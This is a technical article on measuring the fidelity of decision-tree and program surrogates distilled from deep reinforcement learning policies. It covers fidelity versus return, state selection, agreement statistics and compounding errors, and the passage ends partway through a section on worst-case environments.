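# Measuring how faithfully a decision tree or program reproduces a deep reinforcement learning policy

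## What is copied, and what the copy is for

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes its behavior to earn higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that changes is a neural network. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read. Researchers therefore copy such networks into forms that people can read and check, usually a decision tree (branching yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each path) or a short program. The network is called the teacher, and the tree or program is called the surrogate.

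A surrogate can pick the teacher's action in almost every state and still fail at the task, or it can do the task perfectly while behaving quite unlike the teacher. The purpose of the copy determines whether agreement with the teacher or performance on the task matters more.

### The task and the teacher

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process. In cart-pole, a standard toy problem, a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged to the cart's top. The state is what the controller needs to know at one moment, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is the push. Each push leads to a new state, and the process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and the push. The controller receives a reward at each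 time step, here one point as long as the pole stays up.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the total reward in one episode. In cart-pole, it is the number of steps before the pole falls or time runs out. Episodes start from slightly different positions, so comparisons use the expected return, the average over episodes. Many papers also discount rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.

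The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward when policy $\pi$ is in control. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. Suppose a good controller has 150 steps left and rewards are not discounted. When the pole is almost upright, $V$ is 150 and $Q$ is 150 for either push, because the next push can undo a wrong one. When the pole is tipping far to the right, $Q$ might be 150 for a push to the right, which brings the cart back under the pole, and 4 for a push to the left, so the wrong push loses 146 points. A state where the choice of action matters a lot, like this one, is called a critical state.

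### Distillation

Making the surrogate is usually called distillation. In its simplest form, one runs the teacher, records every state it meets and the action it takes there, and fits a tree to these pairs with an ordinary learning algorithm. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives the general loop of recording and fitting. A single round is behavior cloning, and more rounds give DAgger, which adds states that the surrogate reaches and labels them with the action the teacher would take there.

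A tree for cart-pole can be as short as this:

```
is the pole's angular velocity above 0?
    yes: push right
    no:  push left
```

The question in the first line is only an illustration, but the size is realistic. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted a tree with one question and two leaves that earned the maximum return of 200 on their version of cart-pole, as did the original network. Harder tasks need bigger trees. Their tree for the Atari game Pong had 769 nodes, which a computer can check quickly but few people would care to read through.

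Programs can be just as compact. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth until it gets over the top. Kohler and colleagues give a policy for this task that computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one per action, and takes the action with the largest sum.

"The action the teacher takes" is often ambiguous, because many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, while a tree of this kind outputs a single action. The usual fix is to copy the most probable action, which means copying a greedy version of the teacher. This version can perform very differently from the network acting on its probabilities. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, distilled networks trained on a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one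 set of runs, Garrido-Merchán deliberately stopped training early. The figures for those runs imply that the greedy version earned about 0.47 less than the same network acting on its probabilities, in a task where the best possible return is 0.81. Even a perfect copy of the greedy version would have been a poor guide to how the network ordinarily behaves.

### Matching the network or solving the task

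The question of what a copy is for predates deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers extracted if-then rules from neural network classifiers and graded the rules on four criteria: fidelity (how often the rules agree with the network), accuracy (how often the rules are right), consistency from one training run to the next, and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that fidelity and accuracy conflict.

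The argument is short. Let $f_N$ be the network, $f_R$ the rules and $h$ the correct answer. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

On any input that the network gets wrong, the rules can match the network or the truth, but not both. If a network is right 90% of the time, rules that copy it perfectly are also right 90% of the time, while rules that are always right agree with the network on only 90% of inputs. More generally, if the network's error rate is $e$, fidelity and accuracy can add up to at most $2 - e$. Several research groups had extracted rules that generalized better than the original networks. Zhou observed that pushing those rules to 100% fidelity would have lowered their accuracy to the network's level.

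Zhou's solution was to separate two projects that the four-part checklist had combined. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is a tool for getting accurate, readable rules, so Zhou would drop fidelity from the checklist. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand a particular network, so Zhou would drop accuracy instead. Rules that outperform the network are then undesirable, because they do something the network doesn't.

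Distillation usually records only the network's inputs and outputs, which limits how far a surrogate can help a reader understand the network. Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity would show what the network does in each situation but not how the network computes it. Zhou therefore overstates what such a copy can explain by referring to the network's "working mechanism".

The bound of $2 - e$ might suggest that the conflict hardly matters for a good network. With an error rate of 1%, it forces a choice on only 1% of inputs. But a small surrogate also makes mistakes of its own, and a high fidelity score does not guarantee that they are harmless. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, has a clean example from predicting medical insurance costs. The scores are $R^2$ values, the share of variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as perfect:

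| Model | Fit to the network | Fit to the real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate tracks the network closely, yet it predicts real costs worse than a plain linear model trained without the network. Eshbaugh attributes this to the linear copy leaving out the part of the network's behavior that gave it its advantage. The surrogate probably also does worse because it keeps the linear part of the network's function without the nonlinear part that had been compensating for it.

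Using California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of incomes and tested on both that group and the richest tenth. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, but the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle group and better in the richest. The fidelity score alone would not have shown this reversal. These are one-shot predictions, so if anything they are an easier case than an agent, whose errors carry over from one step to the next.

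### Two purposes for a copied agent

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, applied Zhou's distinction to reinforcement learning. Accuracy has no direct counterpart there because the environment provides only reward, not correct actions. In cart-pole, for example, no one has a list of the correct push for every state. Expected return therefore replaces accuracy.

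Bewley's advice follows the same split. He recommends judging the surrogate by return alone if it will replace the teacher, and by fidelity alone if the teacher will stay in charge and the surrogate is there to explain it. He compares running an explanatory surrogate in the environment to fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match.

When a surrogate is meant to explain its teacher, outperforming the teacher counts against it, because the copy has left out some of the teacher's mistakes, and those may be what the reader was looking for. Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door experiment is an example. After fitting a rule list to the teacher, the method edits the rules and keeps an edit only if the return goes up. With the undertrained teachers, the edited program got a higher return than the teacher in all 15 runs and reached the best possible return in 14, but its agreement with the teacher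 was only about 71%. Garrido-Merchán reasonably calls the result "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The program is a good replacement for the teacher because it always reached the goal. But the greedy teacher reached the goal only about 70% of the time, and a reader could not learn about its failures from the program.

Fidelity can be measured in several ways. *ReShap* (2026) uses a typical definition, the percentage of states in which the interpretable policy outputs the same action as the original. This definition doesn't specify which states to count. Bewley lists several sets of states that could be used, along with measures based on return and on the paths the two policies take.

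A made-up example shows how far they can diverge. A robot has to get past a pillar to a goal 20 steps away. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal. The teacher goes round the pillar on the left. Surrogate A copies the teacher in every state on the left-hand path except the first, where it turns right. It then goes round the other side, also in 20 steps, and the two paths meet again only at the goal. Surrogate B copies the teacher everywhere except at step ten, where it walks into the pillar and the episode ends.

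| Measure | What it compares | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-state agreement | Actions in the states the teacher visits | 95% | 95% |
| Surrogate-state agreement | Actions in the states the surrogate visits | 0% to 95% | 90% |
| Agreement in selected states | Actions in states somebody picked out, here the teacher's tenth | 100% | 0% |
| Return | Reward the surrogate earns | 1 | 0 |
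| Return gap | Difference between the surrogate's return and the teacher's | 0 | 1 |
| Occupancy overlap | Shared share of the state-action pairs each policy produces | 0% | 45% |

Teacher-state agreement is identical for a surrogate that always succeeds and one that always fails. A's score comes almost entirely from states on a path that A never takes. This is covariate shift, where the surrogate is fitted and scored on different states from those it encounters when it acts.

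A's surrogate-state agreement depends on what the teacher would do on the right-hand side, which it never visits. The score is 95% if the teacher would walk on to the goal and zero if it would turn back at every point, but A earns full return in both cases. Bewley makes the general point that very different policies can earn the same return, so a return gap of zero does not show how similar two policies are.

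In a student project on a close relative of cart-pole, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) report that their tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as did the network it copied. The network pushed smoothly, while the tree rapidly flipped the force back and forth, a difference that the return does not reflect.

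An occupancy measure is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces when it runs, and Bewley notes that each one belongs to a single policy. A surrogate that matched the teacher's occupancy exactly would therefore match it on every other measure too, but only over the states the teacher visits, because occupancy carries no information about the rest. A tree small enough to read will rarely match exactly, and getting closer does not reliably improve the other measures. In the example, B spends its episode on ten state-action pairs and shares nine with the teacher, which spreads its time evenly over twenty. The overlap is 9/20, and by occupancy the surrogate that hits the pillar is the better copy.

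### Can one surrogate serve both purposes?

Bewley, following Zhou, holds that there is "no coherent halfway point" between replacing the network and explaining it, but not everybody has accepted this. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a fidelity term to the reward, with a coefficient that the user raises for more fidelity or lowers for more return. At intermediate values, a reader cannot tell whether a branch of the resulting tree is there because the network behaves that way or because that behavior increases return.

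A surrogate can use value information and still have the teacher's behavior as its target. A small tree cannot copy everything, so somebody has to decide which disagreements to tolerate. Even when the only aim is to explain the teacher, it is sensible to tolerate those that lose little return. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the teacher's own value function to judge how much worse a surrogate's action is. Return only helps to decide where a close match is most needed, which Bewley's list already allows for under selected states.

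Researchers who want both to explain a policy and to replace it can end up with two surrogates. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turned written explanations of a neural network into executable rules. The neural network tilted antennas in a simulated phone network and earned a return of 11.08. For explaining it, they recommend finely graded rules, the best of which matched 80% of its recorded actions and earned 10.10. For replacing it, they prefer coarser rules that matched 70% and earned 10.88. They describe the returns as fairly similar, and the gap is small, but the rules that matched more actions earned less.

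The purposes are also easy to mix without noticing. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) includes a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at states from the game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out what a decision tree would do. The researchers chose the tree partly because its rules were clear, which is a good reason, and partly because it outperformed the network. Outperforming the network is a reason to deploy the tree, but a weak reason not to use it to explain the network. The task measured whether people could follow the tree, which is useful to know, but not whether they learned anything about the network.

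The hard case for Bewley is a tree that is both deployed and offered as an explanation of the network. Suppose a company tests a network for a year, distills it into a tree, deploys the tree, and tells a regulator that the tree shows how the network decides. The company wants fidelity so that the year of test results counts in the tree's favor. Apart from that, the network's behavior no longer matters much, because the tree now chooses the actions and anyone can read it. To use the test results, the company needs agreement between the tree and the network, so that the results apply to the tree, and it needs return to show that the tree performs the task.

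This is a coherent requirement, not a compromise, because the company needs two separate pass marks and a surplus on one cannot make up for a failure on the other. Zhou's bound also suggests that a tree can meet both when the teacher is good, since the two goals have to conflict only where the teacher is wrong. The argument against compromise therefore applies to a single blended score, but it does not rule out requiring one tree to pass both tests.

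Anyone who repairs a tree that is meant to explain a network has to report the repair. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it earned the maximum return in testing. A formal check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have blamed the network for a failure that distillation had introduced. The researchers added a node by hand at the top of the tree and reran the check, which proved that the repaired tree never loses.

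That proof covers only the tree. Bastani and colleagues do not claim to prove properties of the network, and they say it might have other failures they cannot rule out, although Bewley describes the paper as proving properties of the network. The repaired tree could still describe the network if its documentation marked the top node as an engineer's addition. Otherwise, a reader would think the network had learned the fix.

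## Action agreement state by state

Whether a surrogate is meant to explain its teacher or to replace it, researchers usually begin by counting how often the two choose the same action. For a list of $n$ states, action agreement is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\}$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher, $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. A surrogate that matches the teacher in 920 of 1,000 states scores 92%.

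*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026), which covers explanations of classifiers rather than agents, defines fidelity as agreement under a specified evaluation distribution, so the choice of states is part of the definition. Papers on reinforcement learning often define it less precisely. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, the sum runs over $S$, the paper's symbol for the set of all possible states. It isn't feasible to enumerate every possible Atari screen, and the paper's scores are averages over 100 episodes.

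### Which states to count

Researchers usually measure agreement on the states the teacher visits, but these may be a small part of the state space. According to *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (2024), episodes of a well-performing agent cover a very narrow region of the state space, sometimes too narrow for a tree to learn a working policy from. A high score on such states leaves most of the state space untested. Researchers can also measure agreement on the states the surrogate visits, or on a grid of states chosen without using either policy.

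*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) compared teacher and tree on a grid of states. The grid had 10,000 points for each of two tasks, with 100 steps for each of MountainCar's two variables, position and velocity, and 10 steps for each of cart-pole's four. A grid is the same for every surrogate, involves no sampling noise, and includes states that neither policy has reached. However, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 steps per variable, cart-pole would need 100 million points. For a racing game played from 96-by-96-pixel images, the paper used recorded states instead.

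A grid gives every point equal weight, however rarely an agent reaches it. Dahlin and colleagues suspected that this was why agreement on a grid did not always track performance in cart-pole. Their grid extended to pole angles of 12 degrees, while every episode starts with the pole almost upright. But the grid was too narrow for the velocities. They limited both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05, and in the standard simulation a single push from rest exceeds those limits, changing the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's by about 0.3.

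Agreement can depend heavily on the ranges of the states tested, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the teacher pushes right whenever $\theta + 0.2\,\omega > 0$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle in radians and $\omega$ is its angular velocity. The surrogate is a one-question tree that pushes right whenever $\omega > 0$. If $\theta$ stays within 0.02 of zero and $\omega$ within 0.3 in ordinary running, with all combinations equally likely, the tree agrees with the teacher in 92% of states. On a grid with the ranges that Dahlin and colleagues used, where $\theta$ stays within 0.21 of zero and $\omega$ within 0.05, it agrees in only 51%. Agreement falls because the tree ignores the angle, which almost entirely determines the teacher's choice on the grid but matters less than the angular velocity in ordinary running.

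Burger measured a similar effect by fitting a simple surrogate to a classifier's behavior around each of 50 inputs near the decision boundary, then testing each surrogate on random points near its input. Only 4.3% of the test points fell in the innermost region, and 78.3% fell in the outermost. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than a constant guess, the surrogates averaged 0.74 overall but only 0.26 close to the inputs.

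Weighting can change the score even within one dataset. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the controllers of a team of simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 leaves each. They report 97.9% agreement on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs and an average held-out leaf purity of 94%. A leaf's purity is roughly the share of its states in which the teacher takes the leaf's action. If every state counted equally, purity would be at least as high as agreement. The purity average presumably counts every leaf equally instead, so a leaf that few states reach affects it as much as one that many states reach.

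### Separate episodes and honest intervals

A surrogate needs testing on states it was not fitted to, so each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Splitting individual steps at random puts near-copies of the test states into the training set, because consecutive states are almost the same. Cart-pole, for example, advances only 0.02 seconds per step. If a random 10% of steps go into the test set, about 99% of the test states have at least one direct neighbor in the training set, so a large tree can score well by memorizing.

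Testing on separate episodes also fails if they repeat the training episodes. In the racing experiments by Dahlin and colleagues, the car started every lap of a given track from a standstill at the same spot. They recorded ten laps per track and split the steps 90/10 at random. If neither the teacher nor the simulator adds randomness, the ten laps are identical. The step counts suggest this, since the totals for the three tracks (2,310, 2,500 and 3,320) are all divisible by ten. The better-tuned kernel machines, which classify a new input by comparing it with stored examples, matched the teacher on 100% of the validation states, as one would expect if nearly every validation image had a copy in the training data. Test episodes therefore also need different starting conditions from the training episodes.

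Correlated steps also make a score look more precise than it is. The textbook standard error for a share, $\sqrt{\hat A(1-\hat A)/n}$, assumes $n$ independent states. For 92% agreement on 20,000 states, it gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 percentage points. But suppose the states come from 100 episodes of $m = 200$ steps, and matches within the same episode have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$. The variance then grows by a factor of

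$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$$

The interval widens to ±1.7 points, and the 20,000 states are worth about 960 independent ones.

In practice, one can compute a 95% interval without estimating $\rho$ by drawing whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Burger does the equivalent by resampling the 50 explained inputs rather than the 4,500 test points around each.

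Such an interval covers only one surrogate and one teacher, and another training run may give a different result. Farooq and Iqbal used five random seeds and report agreement of 97.9% ± 1.2 points. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.1 points for 20,000 states. The ±1.2 is probably the spread between runs. If so, the choice of run affects measured agreement far more than the number of test states does.

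Researchers must also choose between pooling all states and averaging the scores of separate episodes. Suppose a surrogate matches the teacher in 5 of the 10 steps of a short episode and in all 190 steps of a long one. The pooled score is 97.5%, while the average of the two episodes is 75%. In a task where it is the short episodes that end in failure, pooling gives the failures little weight.

### When one action dominates

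Suppose a teacher policy that drives a car keeps its speed in 900 of 1,000 test states and brakes in the other 100. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with it in 90% of states, so a score of 92% means little without more detail. One tree could score 92% by braking in 30 of the teacher's 100 braking states and in 10 others, while another could get the same score by braking in 90 of the 100 and in 70 others.

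| Surrogate | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Recall, keeping speed | Recall, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 90% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Reluctant tree | 92% | 0.39 | 98.9% | 30% |
| Eager tree | 92% | 0.65 | 92.2% | 90% |

Recall is the share of the teacher's uses of an action that the surrogate reproduces. Cohen's kappa compares agreement with the level $p_e$ that two policies would reach by chance if each kept its own action frequencies but chose without regard to the state:

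$$\kappa = \frac{\hat A - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The tree that changes speed less often keeps its speed in 96% of states, so its chance agreement with the policy is $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.04 = 0.868$ and $\kappa = 0.052/0.132 = 0.39$. The other tree keeps its speed in 84% of states, which lowers $p_e$ to 0.772 and raises $\kappa$ to 0.65.

A simpler correction compares the surrogate's errors with those of a constant policy, as Burger does for probabilities. Here both trees score $1 - 0.08/0.10 = 0.2$, so neither improves much on never braking, but the score does not distinguish between them. Recall can also overstate a surrogate's fidelity. The teacher brakes in only 56% of the states where the eager tree brakes, compared with 75% for the reluctant tree. It is safest to publish the full table of counts, teacher's action by surrogate's action, so that readers can calculate all of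 these figures.

In real data, some actions are often much more frequent than others. In *ReShap*, one teacher took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, so every surrogate matched it trivially. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports a less extreme case, in which models imitate doctors' treatment decisions. Their AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and is 0.5 for guessing, was about 0.95 when the researchers pooled all decisions, but only somewhat above 0.75 when they scored each action separately and averaged the results.

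Agreement can also be high because the task leaves little choice of action. When the pole is tipping to the right, any competent controller pushes right, whichever network it was copied from. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), which studies copying one classifier into another, controls for this by training a second copy from an independent teacher and measuring how well it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees as well as the first teacher's own copy does, the agreement comes from general competence and not from anything particular to that teacher. The same test would work for agents, but it requires training another teacher.

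### Random choices and near-ties

When a teacher outputs probabilities, comparing only the most probable actions treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same decision. Burger scored the same surrogates both ways near the explained inputs, and the average squared error was 0.20 against the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and 0.11 against its probabilities.

Drawing a random action from each policy and comparing the two draws is no solution. A perfect copy of a teacher that chooses between two actions with equal probability would match it only half the time. It is better to compare the probabilities directly, with total variation distance or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

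$$\mathrm{TV}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Researchers then average the total variation distance or the KL divergence over the test states. Total variation runs from 0 to 1. If the surrogate always takes the teacher's favorite action, the distance is 0.49 for a teacher split 51/49 and 0.01 for one split 99/1, although action agreement is perfect in both cases. KL divergence is infinite in both, because the surrogate gives zero probability to an action the teacher sometimes takes. To use KL divergence, researchers have to give the tree probabilities, for example the mix of teacher actions among the training states in each leaf, with a small amount added so that none is zero.

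These measures capture different aspects of agreement, so it makes sense to report more than one. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which compares a learned treatment policy with doctors, includes three: how often the policy picks the doctor's choice out of 25 options, how much probability it gives to that choice, and the KL divergence.

Action agreement can miss differences in the probabilities that two policies give to actions. In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) distilled a poker solver, a program that computes strategies an opponent can hardly exploit, into a tree. They then gave language models information from the tree and had them predict the solver's probabilities for new hands. Some prompts contained only the tree's path for the hand, while others had a rule that contrasted the hand with another one that the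 solver plays differently in the same situation. For predictions where the models had the solver's most probable action right under both kinds of prompt, action agreement would have been 100%, but the contrasting rule still brought the predicted probabilities 38.8% closer to the solver's.

In many tasks, when the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 51% and 49%, the choice between them hardly matters, and counting every mismatch as an error makes the surrogate look worse than it is. Top-$k$ agreement instead accepts the surrogate's action if it is among the teacher's $k$ most probable. But with two actions, top-2 agreement is always 100%, and with more actions it accepts a second choice even if the teacher gives it only 1%. It works better to accept any action whose probability is within a set tolerance of the highest, such as 0.05. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through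 Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to training data by listing several actions for a state if the teacher gives them similar probability.

Actions with similar probabilities can differ greatly in value, since a half-trained network can be undecided in a state where the choice matters a great deal. One can instead accept actions with nearly the same estimated value, as *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) does when it recommends sets of treatments for sepsis. Doses with similar amounts of intravenous fluid often came out as near-equivalent, which is plausible for some patients. But in one group of cases, very high doses of both fluid and blood-pressure drugs came out as near-equivalent to doing nothing. This may reflect errors in the value estimates more than the patients' actual responses to treatment, and a tolerance based on value is reliable only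 if those estimates are accurate.

A mismatch can do harm even when the two actions have equal value. A poker solver mixes actions of nearly equal value in a given situation, but a player who mixes them in the wrong proportions becomes predictable, and an opponent can exploit that.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a torque, exact matches almost never happen. Researchers use the mean squared error (MSE) instead, or $R^2$, which relates the error to how much the teacher's own actions vary:

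$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\pi(s_i) - \hat\pi(s_i)\big)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi(s))}$$

A surrogate that always outputs the teacher's average action gets an $R^2$ of 0, so $R^2$ already includes a comparison with a constant policy. MSE has no such baseline and depends on the units of the action. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for turning continuous-action policies into rules, uses MSE on test data to compare its surrogates with others.

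Al-Tamari and Kadour used both measures for their pole-balancing tree. The network can apply any torque between −3 and 3. The tree is at most seven questions deep, so it has at most 128 leaves, each of which outputs one fixed torque. Even the best-fitted tree will therefore have some error wherever the network's torque varies within a leaf. They compared the tree with the network on the same recorded states. This tests the tree's output in each state separately, so it doesn't capture the rapid flipping that appears when the tree is in control.

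The choice of states also affects $R^2$. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the network's actions while recording data, to push the pole close to falling, and they emphasized the unsteady first moments of each episode. The network's torques probably vary more in such states, which raises $R^2$ for the same error. For example, with an MSE of 0.04, $R^2$ is 0.98 if the variance of the torques is 2, but only 0.2 if the pole stays steady and the variance falls to 0.05.

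They also describe $R^2$ as a correlation score, but the two can differ. A surrogate that always applied half the teacher's torque would have a correlation of 1 with the teacher. Its $R^2$, by the formula above, would be 0.75 if the teacher's average torque is zero.

To measure agreement on drug doses, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) takes the average absolute difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's, divides it by the largest recorded dose of that drug, and subtracts the result from 1. It computes one score per patient trajectory, which is a sensible unit for resampling. But this measure also has the problem of dominant actions. If doses average 5% of the maximum, a policy that never gives any drug scores 95%.

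### Policies that keep a memory

Some policies choose actions based on earlier events as well as the current observation. The sedation policies, for example, use a recurrent network to summarize the patient's history. For these policies, the input is a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations and actions, and agreement is the share of histories after which the two policies choose the same action.

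To compute agreement between policies with memory, one replays a recorded episode from the beginning and gives both policies the same observations and past actions. Each policy updates its own memory, and one compares their choices at every step. The recorded action goes into both histories even where the surrogate would have chosen differently, so that both policies work from the same past. Starting mid-episode with an empty memory would test the policies in a situation that never arises, as would using a grid over observations. Splitting the data by episode becomes even more important, because each history contains all the earlier ones from its episode.

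A surrogate without memory may be unable to match a teacher that has one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, studied a simulated rescue engineer that follows one of two strategies. It either explores every room before clearing any rubble or clears rubble as soon as it finds it. In some states, both strategies give the same action and diverge only at the next step, so a match there does not show which strategy a surrogate has copied. Now imagine a teacher that remembers which strategy it is following. In a room with rubble, it moves on in 60% of histories and clears the rubble in 40%. A tree that receives only the current observation can match it at most 60% of the time in that room, however large the tree is. Over all observations $o$, the ceiling is

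$$A_{\max} = \sum_o \mu(o)\,\max_a P(a \mid o)$$

where $\mu(o)$ is how often the observation occurs and $P(a \mid o)$ is how often the teacher then takes action $a$.

A low score can therefore come from missing inputs rather than too small a tree. The drone controllers that Farooq and Iqbal copied have memory and receive messages from other drones. Trees that used only the 14 raw observation values reached 78.2% agreement. Adding spatial features raised this to 89.4%, adding message features to 94.7%, and adding task features to 97.9%, all with the same maximum depth. Features that summarize the recent past accounted for fewer than 5% of the trees' splits, so memory seems to have mattered little in this task.

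However, the extra features make the trees harder to interpret as explanations. The feature they use most is the distance to the nearest target, but a drone can sense a target only within two grid cells. The trees may therefore be using information that the network had to infer from messages or memory, or did not have at all.

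## Errors in the states the surrogate reaches itself

Recorded episodes contain only the states the teacher reached. Once the surrogate is in control, one wrong action can lead to a state unlike any in the recordings, where another wrong action is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these compounding errors can make the loss of return grow with the square of the episode's length, even if the surrogate rarely disagrees with the teacher in the teacher's own states.

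### How much a few disagreements can cost

Suppose each episode has $T$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that teacher and surrogate are both deterministic, meaning that each one's action depends only on the state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that they disagree in the state the teacher reaches at step $t$. The average of $e_t$ over all steps is the error rate $e$, so teacher-state agreement is $1-e$.

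Now imagine running both policies from the same starting state, with the same random events in the environment.

1. Until their first disagreement, the two runs are identical, since the same actions under the same random events lead to the same states.
2. If the first disagreement comes at step $t$, it therefore comes in a state that the teacher reaches too. The probability of this is at most $e_t$.
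3. From then on, the worst case is that the teacher earns 1 point per step and the surrogate earns nothing. With $T-t+1$ steps left, counting the current one, the surrogate forfeits at most $T-t+1$ points.

Multiplying the probability by the loss and adding over all steps gives the bound, with $J$ for expected return:

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\;=\;T^2 e$$

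If the disagreements are spread evenly over the episode, the first sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2e$. The loss can reach $T^2e$ only if every disagreement occurs at the first step, where the most reward can be lost.

With an error rate of 1% over 200 steps, the bound on the loss in return is 400 points, twice the maximum return. If the disagreements are evenly spread, the bound is 201, which is still above the maximum of 200, so 99% agreement alone guarantees nothing about return. Under the first bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require at least 99.975% agreement.

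Counting the episodes that contain no disagreement is often more informative. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a disagreement, about 13% of 200-step episodes ($0.99^{200}$) contain none, and half of all episodes have diverged by step 69.

Disagreements are rarely independent, because neighboring states are similar. If they come in runs of 20 steps, a 1% error rate over 200-step episodes amounts to one run in every ten episodes, and about 90% of episodes have no disagreement. The share of episodes without a disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 99% at the same 99% agreement rate. It is 0 if every episode has at least one disagreement, and 99% if one episode in a hundred contains all of them.

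If both policies are deterministic, the share of episodes in which they agree at every step is the same whichever policy acts. Suppose the teacher runs an episode and the surrogate would have taken the same action at every step. With the same start and the same random events, the surrogate would have taken the same first action, reached the same second state, and so on to the end. The same argument holds with the roles swapped, and for the first $t$ steps of an episode. The time to first disagreement therefore has the same distribution under both policies, and recordings of the teacher are enough to measure it.

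Agreement per state can depend on which policy acts, because after the first disagreement the two policies can visit different states. For example, the robot that walks into the pillar agreed with the teacher on 95% of the teacher's states and 90% of its own, although every episode contained a disagreement whichever of the two acted.

### The worst case and the harmless case

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) describes an environment, originally from Ross and Bagnell, that attains the quadratic bound. From the starting state, one action leads to room 1 and the other to room 2, and the agent stays in that room for the rest of the episode. The agent earns a point each time it takes the action the teacher would take. The teacher always goes to room 1, so its recordings contain no examples from room 2.

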